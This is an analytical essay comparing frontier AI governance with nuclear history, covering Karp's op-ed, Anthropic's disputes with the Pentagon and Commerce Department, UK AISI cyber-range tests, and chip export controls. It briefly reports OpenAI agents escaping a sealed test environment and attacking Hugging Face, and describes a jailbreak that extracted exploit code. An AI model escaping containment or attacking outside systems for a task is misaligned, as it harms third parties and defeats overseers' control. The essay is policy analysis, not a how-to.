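Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the Pentagon, drew the second lesson in *The New York Times* within days of the film's release. In *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, Karp (2023) accepted that fears about AI were "not unjustified" and wanted guardrails on its connections to power grids, weapons networks and air traffic control. But he called halting development misguided, arguing that America's adversaries would not stop for "theatrical debates" about ethics.

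Karp mainly criticized Silicon Valley. Google employees had protested against a Pentagon contract in 2018, and Microsoft employees against an army contract in 2019. He complained that many engineers would write software to place advertisements but not for the Marines. He ended with Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, which had asked for "quick action" and permanent contact between the government and physicists. Karp wanted the same partnership for AI, and he acknowledged that Palantir had a stake in it. That December he submitted a statement to a Senate forum on AI and national security, where his audience included people who write budgets.

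The letter is an awkward model. Einstein and Szilard feared a German bomb, but Germany never came close to building one. Einstein later called signing the letter his biggest regret, as Gibbons notes, and Szilard spent the summer of 1945 trying to limit what he had started. Karp also quotes Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something "technically sweet, you go ahead and do it" and argue about it afterwards. He takes this as evidence of a bias toward action. Oppenheimer made the remark in 1954, while discussing how he and his colleagues might have responded to the hydrogen bomb in 1949 if a good design had existed then. None did, and he had advised against going ahead.

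That episode is a better test of Karp's argument than the 1939 letter. After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, some scientists and officials wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. Oppenheimer chaired the committee that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, and all eight members at its October meeting opposed the programme. They doubted that anyone knew how to build the weapon, and they thought America's growing stock of atomic bombs was enough to deter a Soviet attack. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the hydrogen bomb might become "a weapon of genocide". Truman overruled them in January 1950, largely because he believed the Soviets could build one too.

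Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have read American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. This is good evidence for Karp's claim that rivals will proceed regardless, but it doesn't show how much the United States would have lost by delaying. The United States tested a full-scale device in November 1952, and the Soviets did not test a comparable two-stage bomb until November 1955. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued that the United States could safely have waited to see what the Soviets did, because its atomic arsenal gave it time to catch up.

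With AI, the danger of hesitating depends on how long a lead lasts and whether the side that falls behind can recover. Karp discusses neither and assumes that adversaries will punish hesitation. In 1949 the committee had an estimate of the consequences of hesitating, based on weapons the country already had, but nobody has an equally solid estimate for AGI.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

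A contract made the third lesson prominent in early 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). Unlike the reluctant contractors Karp had complained about, Anthropic was willing to work with the government, but it would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

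The Pentagon wanted to use Claude in all legal scenarios, according to Fortune (2026). It argued that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto lawful military operations. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he argued that the two disputed uses had never been in Anthropic's contracts, and that in a few cases AI could undermine democratic values or was not yet reliable enough for the job.

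When talks failed, Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, did more than end the contract. On 27 February and 3 March they designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger government systems. They told every federal agency to stop using its products permanently and barred defence contractors from all business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out these measures in her August *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and described the government's supporting record as "slim". She ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, as Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

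On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a case about a parallel designation under a different law. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible Pentagon operation would violate its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority found it reasonable to fear that the model might fail to follow instructions during an operation and that people could die as a result.

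The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The law in the California case requires a bad motive, and the appeals judges did not dispute that Anthropic had none. They held that their own law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge thought that both laws require malice. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, while other agencies may use it. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse thought the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

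Erik Torenberg of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had written about the dispute in March in a personal essay on the firm's website, *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026). He asks readers to imagine that a private company has built the atomic bomb in 1945, when an invasion of Japan could kill enormous numbers of people. The company's Oppenheimer calls Truman to report a successful test, and Truman says he will buy the two bombs in stock. Oppenheimer replies that his board is uncomfortable with attacking cities. He offers a demonstration, or a bomb with a switch that disarms it over populated areas, and keeps unrestricted bombs for the company.

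Torenberg says it is not obvious how Truman should respond. But he argues that if AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes, the only question left is "whom to entrust" with its military use. Critics of the government must then, in his view, explain why someone else deserves that power. He admits that the government will not always be the most responsible steward.

The real Oppenheimer would have agreed with much of this in 1945. He and the other three physicists on the panel wrote that scientists had no special competence to solve the political and military problems the bomb had created. That October, he told Truman he felt he had blood on his hands. Truman was disgusted and later called him a "cry-baby scientist". Torenberg retells the film's version of the meeting to show how completely everyone assumed the government was in charge.

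Oppenheimer had gone to the White House to argue for international control. By one account, Truman asked him when the Soviets would get the bomb, and when Oppenheimer said he didn't know, Truman said they never would. The Soviets had one within four years. Even when an elected leader has the right to make a decision, he may need advice he doesn't want to hear.

Torenberg's story also makes its company look worse than Anthropic in two ways. The disarming switch would block the only use Truman had for the bomb, whereas Anthropic excluded two uses and allowed many others. Truman also had no other supplier, while the Pentagon could buy models from Anthropic's competitors. Having other suppliers is a good reason for the Pentagon to switch, but not obviously a reason to stop contractors from using Claude for civilian work.

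The Pentagon's supporters have a reasonable answer to the first point. Someone has to decide whether an operation counts as mass surveillance, and a commander cannot have a supplier reopen that question halfway through. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote for the America First Policy Institute that a company is free to decline the government's business, but creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a Trump-aligned think tank also cited Anthropic's own warnings about frontier AI when it backed the Pentagon in court. On the other side, former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported a rehearing and said that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI, according to Foretek's *Catholic Scholars,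 Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026).

Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, starts from the same fact as Torenberg, that companies may not own nuclear weapons. His *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* concludes that governments should control AI as they control nuclear technology. Daalder wants the state to regulate the companies building the most powerful models, whereas Torenberg wants it to have access to those models.

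### Inventors whom the government comes to distrust

Amodei recommends Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to his staff and has likened himself to Szilard, according to Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian version of a *Foreign Affairs* article. Szilard is a closer match than Oppenheimer. He pushed for the bomb because he was afraid of who else might build it, and then tried to limit its use. The army also distrusted him. In 1942 Groves wanted to intern him as an enemy alien, but the secretary of war refused. Unlike Amodei, whose company owns Claude and could say no, Szilard could only write petitions because the army owned the bomb.

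The Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, citing his past Communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. In 1954, a hearing board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring the clearance, and the commission agreed. Gardels calls this "the other Oppenheimer moment" and feared in 2023 that Altman would suffer something similar for urging cooperation with China on AI.

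Oppenheimer admitted at his hearing that he had lied to wartime security officers about an approach from a friend with Soviet contacts, so Gardels oversimplifies in describing his only offences as his views on the hydrogen bomb and international control. Still, the process was unfair enough that the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, voided the decision in 2022. Judge Lin's account of the Anthropic case resembles this episode, with the government using a security label to punish a critic. The appeals court's account bears little resemblance to it, because Oppenheimer had only given advice and had no means of stopping a weapon from carrying out an order.

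### Does a company head have a finger on the button?

In a September 2026 article, Rebecca Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with an American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Altman and Amodei, she argues, are also individuals whose decisions could eventually harm millions of people. She cites a *New Yorker* profile in which a former colleague of Altman's doubted he was "the guy who should have his finger on the button". She adds that Amodei himself called in June for the government to be able to stop risky releases.

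The main difference, as Gibbons recognises, is that a missile kills directly while a released model does harm later, when people misuse it. This matters more than she allows, because nobody can recall a missile, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close accounts or withdraw the model. Releasing such a model therefore involves a long series of decisions. Her comparison works best for open-weight models, which the developer cannot take back.

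The president also has exclusive authority over American nuclear launches, so deciding against one prevents it. No company head has that control over advanced AI. If Altman holds back a model, as OpenAI recently did with its most advanced one, a competitor may release something similar a few months later. Any company head can make that decision alone, so preventing a release would require all of them to hold back.

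Gibbons's strongest point is that presidents face more guardrails than company heads do. Voters choose a president, Congress can impeach one, and officers can refuse an illegal order, while company heads answer to investors. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but employees and investors revolted and he was back within five days. The presidential guardrails are weaker than they look, though, since impeachment takes weeks and a launch takes minutes. Company heads also face some outside authority, as the government's June 2026 order against Anthropic showed.

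The history of sole authority supports her case better than the comparison does. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no further atomic bomb should fall on Japan without his express permission. Presidential control began as a way to restrain the military, but it survived largely because a president might have only minutes to respond to incoming missiles, too little time to consult anyone. AI companies face no such time pressure when they decide whether to release a model. They spend weeks or months on testing, which leaves time for a second person, or a regulator, to say no. The case for requiring someone else's consent is therefore stronger for AI releases than for nuclear launches.

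Gibbons cites the Anthropic dispute as an example of the government punishing a company for caution, and writes that the courts had found the Pentagon's action unlawful. She does not mention that the appeals court had upheld the parallel designation four days before her article appeared.

### Omaar's objection

Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, replied to Karp in July 2023 with *No, We Aren't in an Oppenheimer Moment for AI*, which rejected the comparison between AI and the atomic bomb. She argued that a bomb either explodes and causes a catastrophe or doesn't and leaves the world the same, while AI has many outcomes at once. A language model might suggest ways to design a chemical weapon and also help to find drugs faster. She concluded that policymakers don't face an all-or-nothing decision and should encourage useful AI as well as limit its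 risks. She also thought that AI could still do very little and that talk of existential risk was entirely speculative.

Later events have undercut her claim about capability. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a sealed test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information for their task, as Gibbons recounts. Her description of the bomb is also wrong. Nuclear weapons have shaped world politics since 1945 without anyone exploding another in war. Karp quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling on this point: "The power to hurt is bargaining power." Nuclear technology also left options between catastrophe and nothing. In 1946 Oppenheimer proposed putting the dangerous activities under international control and leaving the safer ones, such as research and medicine, to individual countries, which is close to the balance Omaar wants.

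The best reply to her is that the comparison only requires a few people to be making early choices that everyone else will find hard to reverse, even if AI doesn't physically resemble a bomb. A few people did make such choices in 1945, and it is at least plausible that the same is true for AGI.

But Omaar is right to distrust the word "moment", because nuclear history had several, and the people involved had different options at each. Karp reasons from 1939, when physicists asked a government to start work on a weapon. Klare reasons from the summer of 1945, when the government had the weapon and had to decide whether to use it. Schallenberg reasons from roughly 1946, when diplomats tried to agree on controls. An official who invokes Oppenheimer without giving a year could be asking for any of these.

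## The CIA director's "digital nuclear weapons" and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 30 June 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons in a speech at a technology conference in Washington. For the previous two and a half weeks, the Commerce Department had controlled who could use two such models, both made by Anthropic. Some journalists took the speech as a defence of those controls, although Ratcliffe did not mention them.

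### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defending software. Fable 5 was available to everyone. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor its conversations and block requests that appear to ask for help with hacking. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead.

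At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop any foreign national from using either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. No government had forced a company to withdraw a frontier model before, according to The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*.

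The government did not publish the order, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

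Anthropic thought this was a poor reason to withdraw a product with hundreds of millions of users. It reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the order kept foreigners from getting help they could easily get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a commercial interest in putting the product back on sale.

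On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These were a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed offline.

OpenAI announced its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the same day. At the administration's request, it first gave the model to about 20 partners whom the government had approved individually, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI described this as voluntary, but in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) it objected to making it "the long-term default", because that would keep the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

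Commerce lifted the remaining controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included proactively detecting and addressing security risks, according to a letter described by the German broadcaster DW. It had also trained a new classifier that it said blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 percent of cases but blocked harmless coding requests more often. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI opened Sol to the public on 9 July, after the administration had approved a broad release.

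### What Ratcliffe meant

The CIA published Ratcliffe's prepared text as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026). He said he had discussed frontier models with many of Trump's national security and economic advisers, and that it would "not be misplaced" to call the models' capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons".

Just before this, he said that AI progress around the world would raise the stakes in America's competition with its adversaries, and just after, he promised to do everything possible to get CIA officers the best tools. Much of the speech was about buying technology faster. "We can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging technology," he said. The agency used to take up to 24 months to acquire a new product, plus at least nine more for a security assessment, and he wanted to complete most purchases within six months.

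Ratcliffe used the comparison to argue that the CIA should adopt AI quickly, because the technology is powerful and rivals want it too. He also said the agency would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". He seems to have meant that AI matters as much as nuclear weapons to the balance of power between states, not that it needs the same precautions.

Insurance Journal (2026) reported the speech in roughly this sense, as a warning that the United States must move quickly. The Straits Times called it a "tacit defence" of the administration's hard line on releasing powerful models. The speech partly supports this second reading, because Ratcliffe also said that adversaries were working to steal and manipulate American advances and that Trump was determined to stop them. But he gave no reason for cutting off these two models or their users.

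The speech came 18 days after the order, on the day Commerce lifted it, so the speech cannot have been the government's original justification. Ratcliffe mentioned conversations with other advisers, so officials may have been making the comparison in private when Lutnick acted, but Ratcliffe did not say when those conversations took place. Lutnick's public statement, quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), was about agreement within the government and America's leadership in AI.

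### What the models can do to a computer network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to measure how well models can attack such networks. It has about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

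In April, AISI gave Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model took over the whole network in three attempts, which no model had done before, and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second test, "Cooling Tower," which it did in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes "Cooling Tower" as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

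The results are impressive, but the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the tests did not penalize the models for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

AISI did not test Mythos 5 in these experiments. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes Mythos 5 as modestly better than Mythos Preview. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on tests that mostly measure writing exploits, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding vulnerabilities.

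Fable 5 was a smaller threat than Mythos 5 as long as its safeguards worked. When Fable 5's classifiers blocked a request, Opus 4.8, which the government never restricted, answered instead. In one set of tests listed by Epoch AI, where a model has to complete an entire attack, Opus 4.8 succeeded 16.6 percent of the time, compared with 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview and 36.7 percent for Mythos 5.

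### How far the weapons comparison holds

Hijacking a company network is far less destructive than bombing Hiroshima. One of the most destructive cyberattacks has been NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence launched against Ukraine in June 2017 and which spread around the world within hours. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion, but nobody has shown that the attack killed anyone directly. An attack on a power or water system could kill people, and the Cooling Tower result is a reason to take that risk seriously. Still, predicting a disaster on a nuclear scale from a seven-step simulation requires many assumptions.

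Cyberattacks can be much more numerous than nuclear strikes, though, because each nuclear weapon needs its own fissile material, whereas one model can attempt many attacks at once. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 100-million-token run on its network cost about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A government preparing for such attacks should probably worry more about thousands of hospitals and small firms with weak security than about one decisive strike.

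The comparison is more accurate about speed. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and the NotPetya malware took little longer to cripple the shipping company Maersk. But much cyber damage can be repaired in a way that a bombed city cannot. Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in about ten days, though not every victim can recover so well, and nobody can take back stolen data.

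A company can also withdraw access to a model on its own servers, as Anthropic did when it shut down Fable 5, but it can't do so with an open-weight model. In July AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It cautioned that this didn't show whether open-weight models would match the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly. An order like the one in June might therefore give defenders only a few months to prepare.

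Defenders can use those months to find and fix flaws in their software with the same models that attackers would use to find them, whereas a nuclear warhead can't make a city more resistant to a blast. Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations after some companies began checking their software with Mythos Preview. The count was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above in May.

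Some of that increase may have come from more spending on the search, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

The order of 12 June took Mythos away from defenders as well as possible attackers. About 200 firms had access to it that month, including Apple and Microsoft. When the government relaxed the order two weeks later, defenders were the first to get the model back. Officials were treating Mythos 5 as something the right people should use as soon as possible, so the comparison to a nuclear weapon fits poorly.

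### The Atomic Energy Act and restricted data

Congress faced a similar problem after the war, when it had to decide who could know how to make a bomb. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. The new Atomic Energy Commission could release anything it thought safe to publish.

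Lawyers later described such information as "born secret". Ordinary government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but restricted data is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen working alone. Someone who passed it on intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

The act suited the nuclear industry of 1946 fairly well. Nearly everyone in America who knew the important secrets worked for the government or its contractors, often at guarded sites, and the FBI could investigate people before they got access. Anyone who learned the secrets improperly still had to obtain fissile material to build a bomb.

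But the act couldn't control what people abroad already knew or could work out. It ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs, but Britain built its own anyway. It was also hard to control what Americans worked out. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

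The 1946 act restricted what people could know, while Commerce's order against Anthropic restricted who could use a service. Fable 5's users never received its weights, and the techniques for finding software flaws are not secret. The FBI could investigate thousands of nuclear workers, but no agency can investigate hundreds of millions of customers, so an order aimed at foreigners cut off Americans too. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for evaluating users' nationality.

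Screening scientists by nationality would also have been awkward for the wartime laboratories. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that built the first reactor in 1942.

Model weights are a closer match for restricted data, because whoever has them has the model. But no American law makes them secret from the moment a company produces them. A Biden administration rule covering AI chips would also have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it.

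### Licensing without a statute

In June 2026, Commerce had no general rule for frontier models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that Lutnick most likely used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. This law lets Commerce privately tell a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but it had not used one to cut off every foreigner from a product that previously needed no licence.

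If Lutnick did use that power, the nuclear comparison could help him in a legal dispute, since restricting a model would be easier to defend if officials could show a link to weapons of mass destruction. But no public evidence shows that he relied on it. The vulnerabilities in the Amazon report had nothing obvious to do with building such weapons.

Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the government's approach "effectively a backdoor licensing regime" (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Dean Ball, who had criticised the proposed Manhattan Project for AGI and later advised the Trump administration, complained of an informal licensing regime without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Lutnick's statement that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 supported their case,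 because no law required a company to get approval before releasing a model.

Critics also feared that officials could favour some companies over others, since the government had published no criteria and offered no appeal. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over its supply-chain designation, so some people suspected that the government was singling it out. OpenAI's limited release two weeks later is evidence that officials had wider concerns, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's.

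The administration wanted to keep advanced hacking abilities away from criminals and hostile states. On 2 June Trump had directed agencies to set up a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before wider release. The framework did not yet exist when officials learned of the jailbreak. Benno Kass, a Commerce spokesman, said the department had worked to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security".

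A defender of the order could add that publishing the details of a jailbreak would teach it to attackers, and that Congress can't pass a law within hours. These are good reasons for a short emergency order, but they don't explain why the government couldn't publish the standard a company has to meet, or why it cut off Mythos 5's foreign partners along with Fable 5's ordinary users.

Anthropic agreed with the government that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but wrote that they should do so through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It disagreed with how the government had used its power in this case.

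The nuclear precedent supports Anthropic on that point. During the war the army kept the bomb secret largely on the president's authority, much as Lutnick acted without a new law. Less than a year after Hiroshima, Congress replaced that arrangement with a statute that defined the secrets and gave a commission power to release them. The statute was far harsher than anything Anthropic faced, but its terms were public. An official who believes frontier models are digital nuclear weapons has good reason to ask Congress for a law.

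## AI chips compared with fissile material in export controls

The June order against Anthropic restricted who could use two finished models. The US government has mostly tried to control AI earlier, by limiting who can buy the chips needed to train and run it. Supporters of this policy often compare advanced chips with plutonium or enriched uranium.

### Why chips look like AI's plutonium

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that governments should "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They focus on chips because algorithms and data are intangible and spread easily, while chips are physical objects that someone has to make, ship and install. Large training runs need tens of thousands of chips, which officials can in principle count.

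AI chips also come from only a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Those machines probably resemble enrichment plants more closely than chips resemble uranium. ASML sells only a few dozen a year, each the size of a bus, and no Chinese company has been able to buy one.

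Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero (2024) were more sceptical of nuclear comparisons but accepted this part. In *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, they called the need for finite physical inputs the one fortunate similarity for anyone hoping to control both technologies.

Chips are easier to control than uranium in one way, because engineers can build controls into the chip itself. They can design a chip to estimate its location by timing signals from known landmarks, and to shut down in a country where it isn't allowed.

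Hendrycks and colleagues compare the effect of compute on an AI model's abilities with the effect of fissile material on a bomb's yield. Unlike fissile material, however, chips have no critical mass. A state with half the plutonium it needs can't build a bomb, whereas a developer with half the chips can train for twice as long or accept a somewhat weaker model. Inspectors therefore can't set a number of chips equivalent to the material needed for one bomb.

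Chips also age much faster than fissile material. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, while an AI chip is out of date in perhaps five. A country that relies on smuggled chips therefore has to keep smuggling in newer ones, whereas it could keep a bomb's worth of smuggled plutonium for good.

### From the 2022 controls to the diffusion rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them, chipmaking equipment, and goods for Chinese supercomputers, and BIS tightened the controls a year later (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

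The US government tightened its chip export controls in 2023 partly because Nvidia had found a legal way to keep selling to China. The 2022 rule covered chips that were both powerful and very fast at exchanging data with each other, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections. The 2023 rule dropped the connection test and set limits based on processing power instead, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit under them.

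Nuclear suppliers also work close to a legal threshold. Many research reactors run on uranium enriched to just under 20 percent, the threshold for highly enriched uranium. That threshold has a physical basis, because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb rises steeply as enrichment falls. Regulators have to keep changing the threshold for chips, however, as engineers design around it.

Chips have also proved harder to count than fissile material. CSIS cites estimates that more than a million of Nvidia's downgraded chips reached China through grey markets, and that Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. By contrast, the estimate of the world's separated plutonium has a margin of error of about 2 percent.

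In June 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, complained that people talked about chips as though they could be "smuggled in the back of a briefcase", according to Benzinga's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Dismisses AI Chip Smuggling Fears*. The servers that hold the chips are indeed heavy, but they ship as ordinary commercial freight, so a smuggler needs false paperwork more than a hiding place. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, has called chip smuggling to China "just a fact", as quoted by the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for location checks on chips.

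The Biden administration's last attempt to control AI chip exports, the diffusion rule of January 2025, was the one that most resembled nuclear controls. It covered the whole world, sorting countries into three tiers and setting strict caps on chip purchases (SemiAnalysis, 2025). Close allies could buy freely, China and other arms-embargoed countries could buy almost nothing, and most of the world fell in between.

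Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) called the rule essential to winning the competition with China and asked the Trump administration to strengthen it. In May 2025, BIS instead announced that it would not enforce the rule. Chip companies and friendly governments had objected to it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping the tiers but treating India, Israel and Poland better.

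The NPT also puts countries into unequal classes, but its members signed it and got something in return, while the countries in the middle tier never agreed to their chip limits. The United States could set those limits alone because nearly all the best chips relied on American technology. The limits gave these countries good reason to look for another supplier.

### Amodei's remark and the replies

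In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The chip was more powerful than any Nvidia had been allowed to sell in China since the controls began. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026, replaced a presumption that the bureau would refuse a licence with a review of each case.

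Under the conditions published in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the seller had shipped to customers in the United States, and buyers had to screen out unauthorised remote users. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25 percent tariff on them as they passed through the country.

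Five days later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Dario Amodei about the sales. "I think this is crazy," he said in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." According to eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026), he added that it was like selling the weapons and bragging that Boeing had made the casings. The Boeing remark mocked the argument that America wins if Chinese AI runs on American hardware.

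Amodei compared chips with finished weapons, which is a much stronger claim than comparing them with uranium. An H200 does nothing until somebody trains or loads a model on it, and most of its uses after that are harmless. The comparison works better in that both buyers would get more of something they already had, since China could already make its own AI chips and strong models, and North Korea already has nuclear weapons.

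The United States' actual nuclear dealings with North Korea offer a better parallel. In 1994 the United States agreed to arrange two power reactors for North Korea, of a type poorly suited to making bombs, if it froze its plutonium production. The deal collapsed in 2002 and 2003, with the reactors unfinished, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Like the H200 licences, the agreement was meant to allow civilian use under conditions that prevented military use. An opponent of the licences could cite it as a warning that such conditions can fail, without likening chip sales to selling bombs.

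Both sides had money at stake. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, who would benefit from better chips. It was also criticising Nvidia, a business partner. Two months earlier, Nvidia and Microsoft had said they planned to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic.

Officials had argued for the sales before Amodei spoke. Kessler said selling the H200 "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Axios (2026) reported that Sacks opposed a bill by Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and endorsed a post saying the bill would undermine the president.

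Mast's view was closer to Amodei's. When he introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, he said it would let Congress oversee chip sales to adversaries "just as it does with arms sales" (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025)). Arms sales are a more modest comparison than nuclear weapons, because governments sell arms all the time and the question is who approves the sale. Mast's committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 the day after Amodei's interview, according to Lawfare. In February, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, met Amodei and announced a bill with the Republican Jim Banks to ban some chip sales to China (Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026)).

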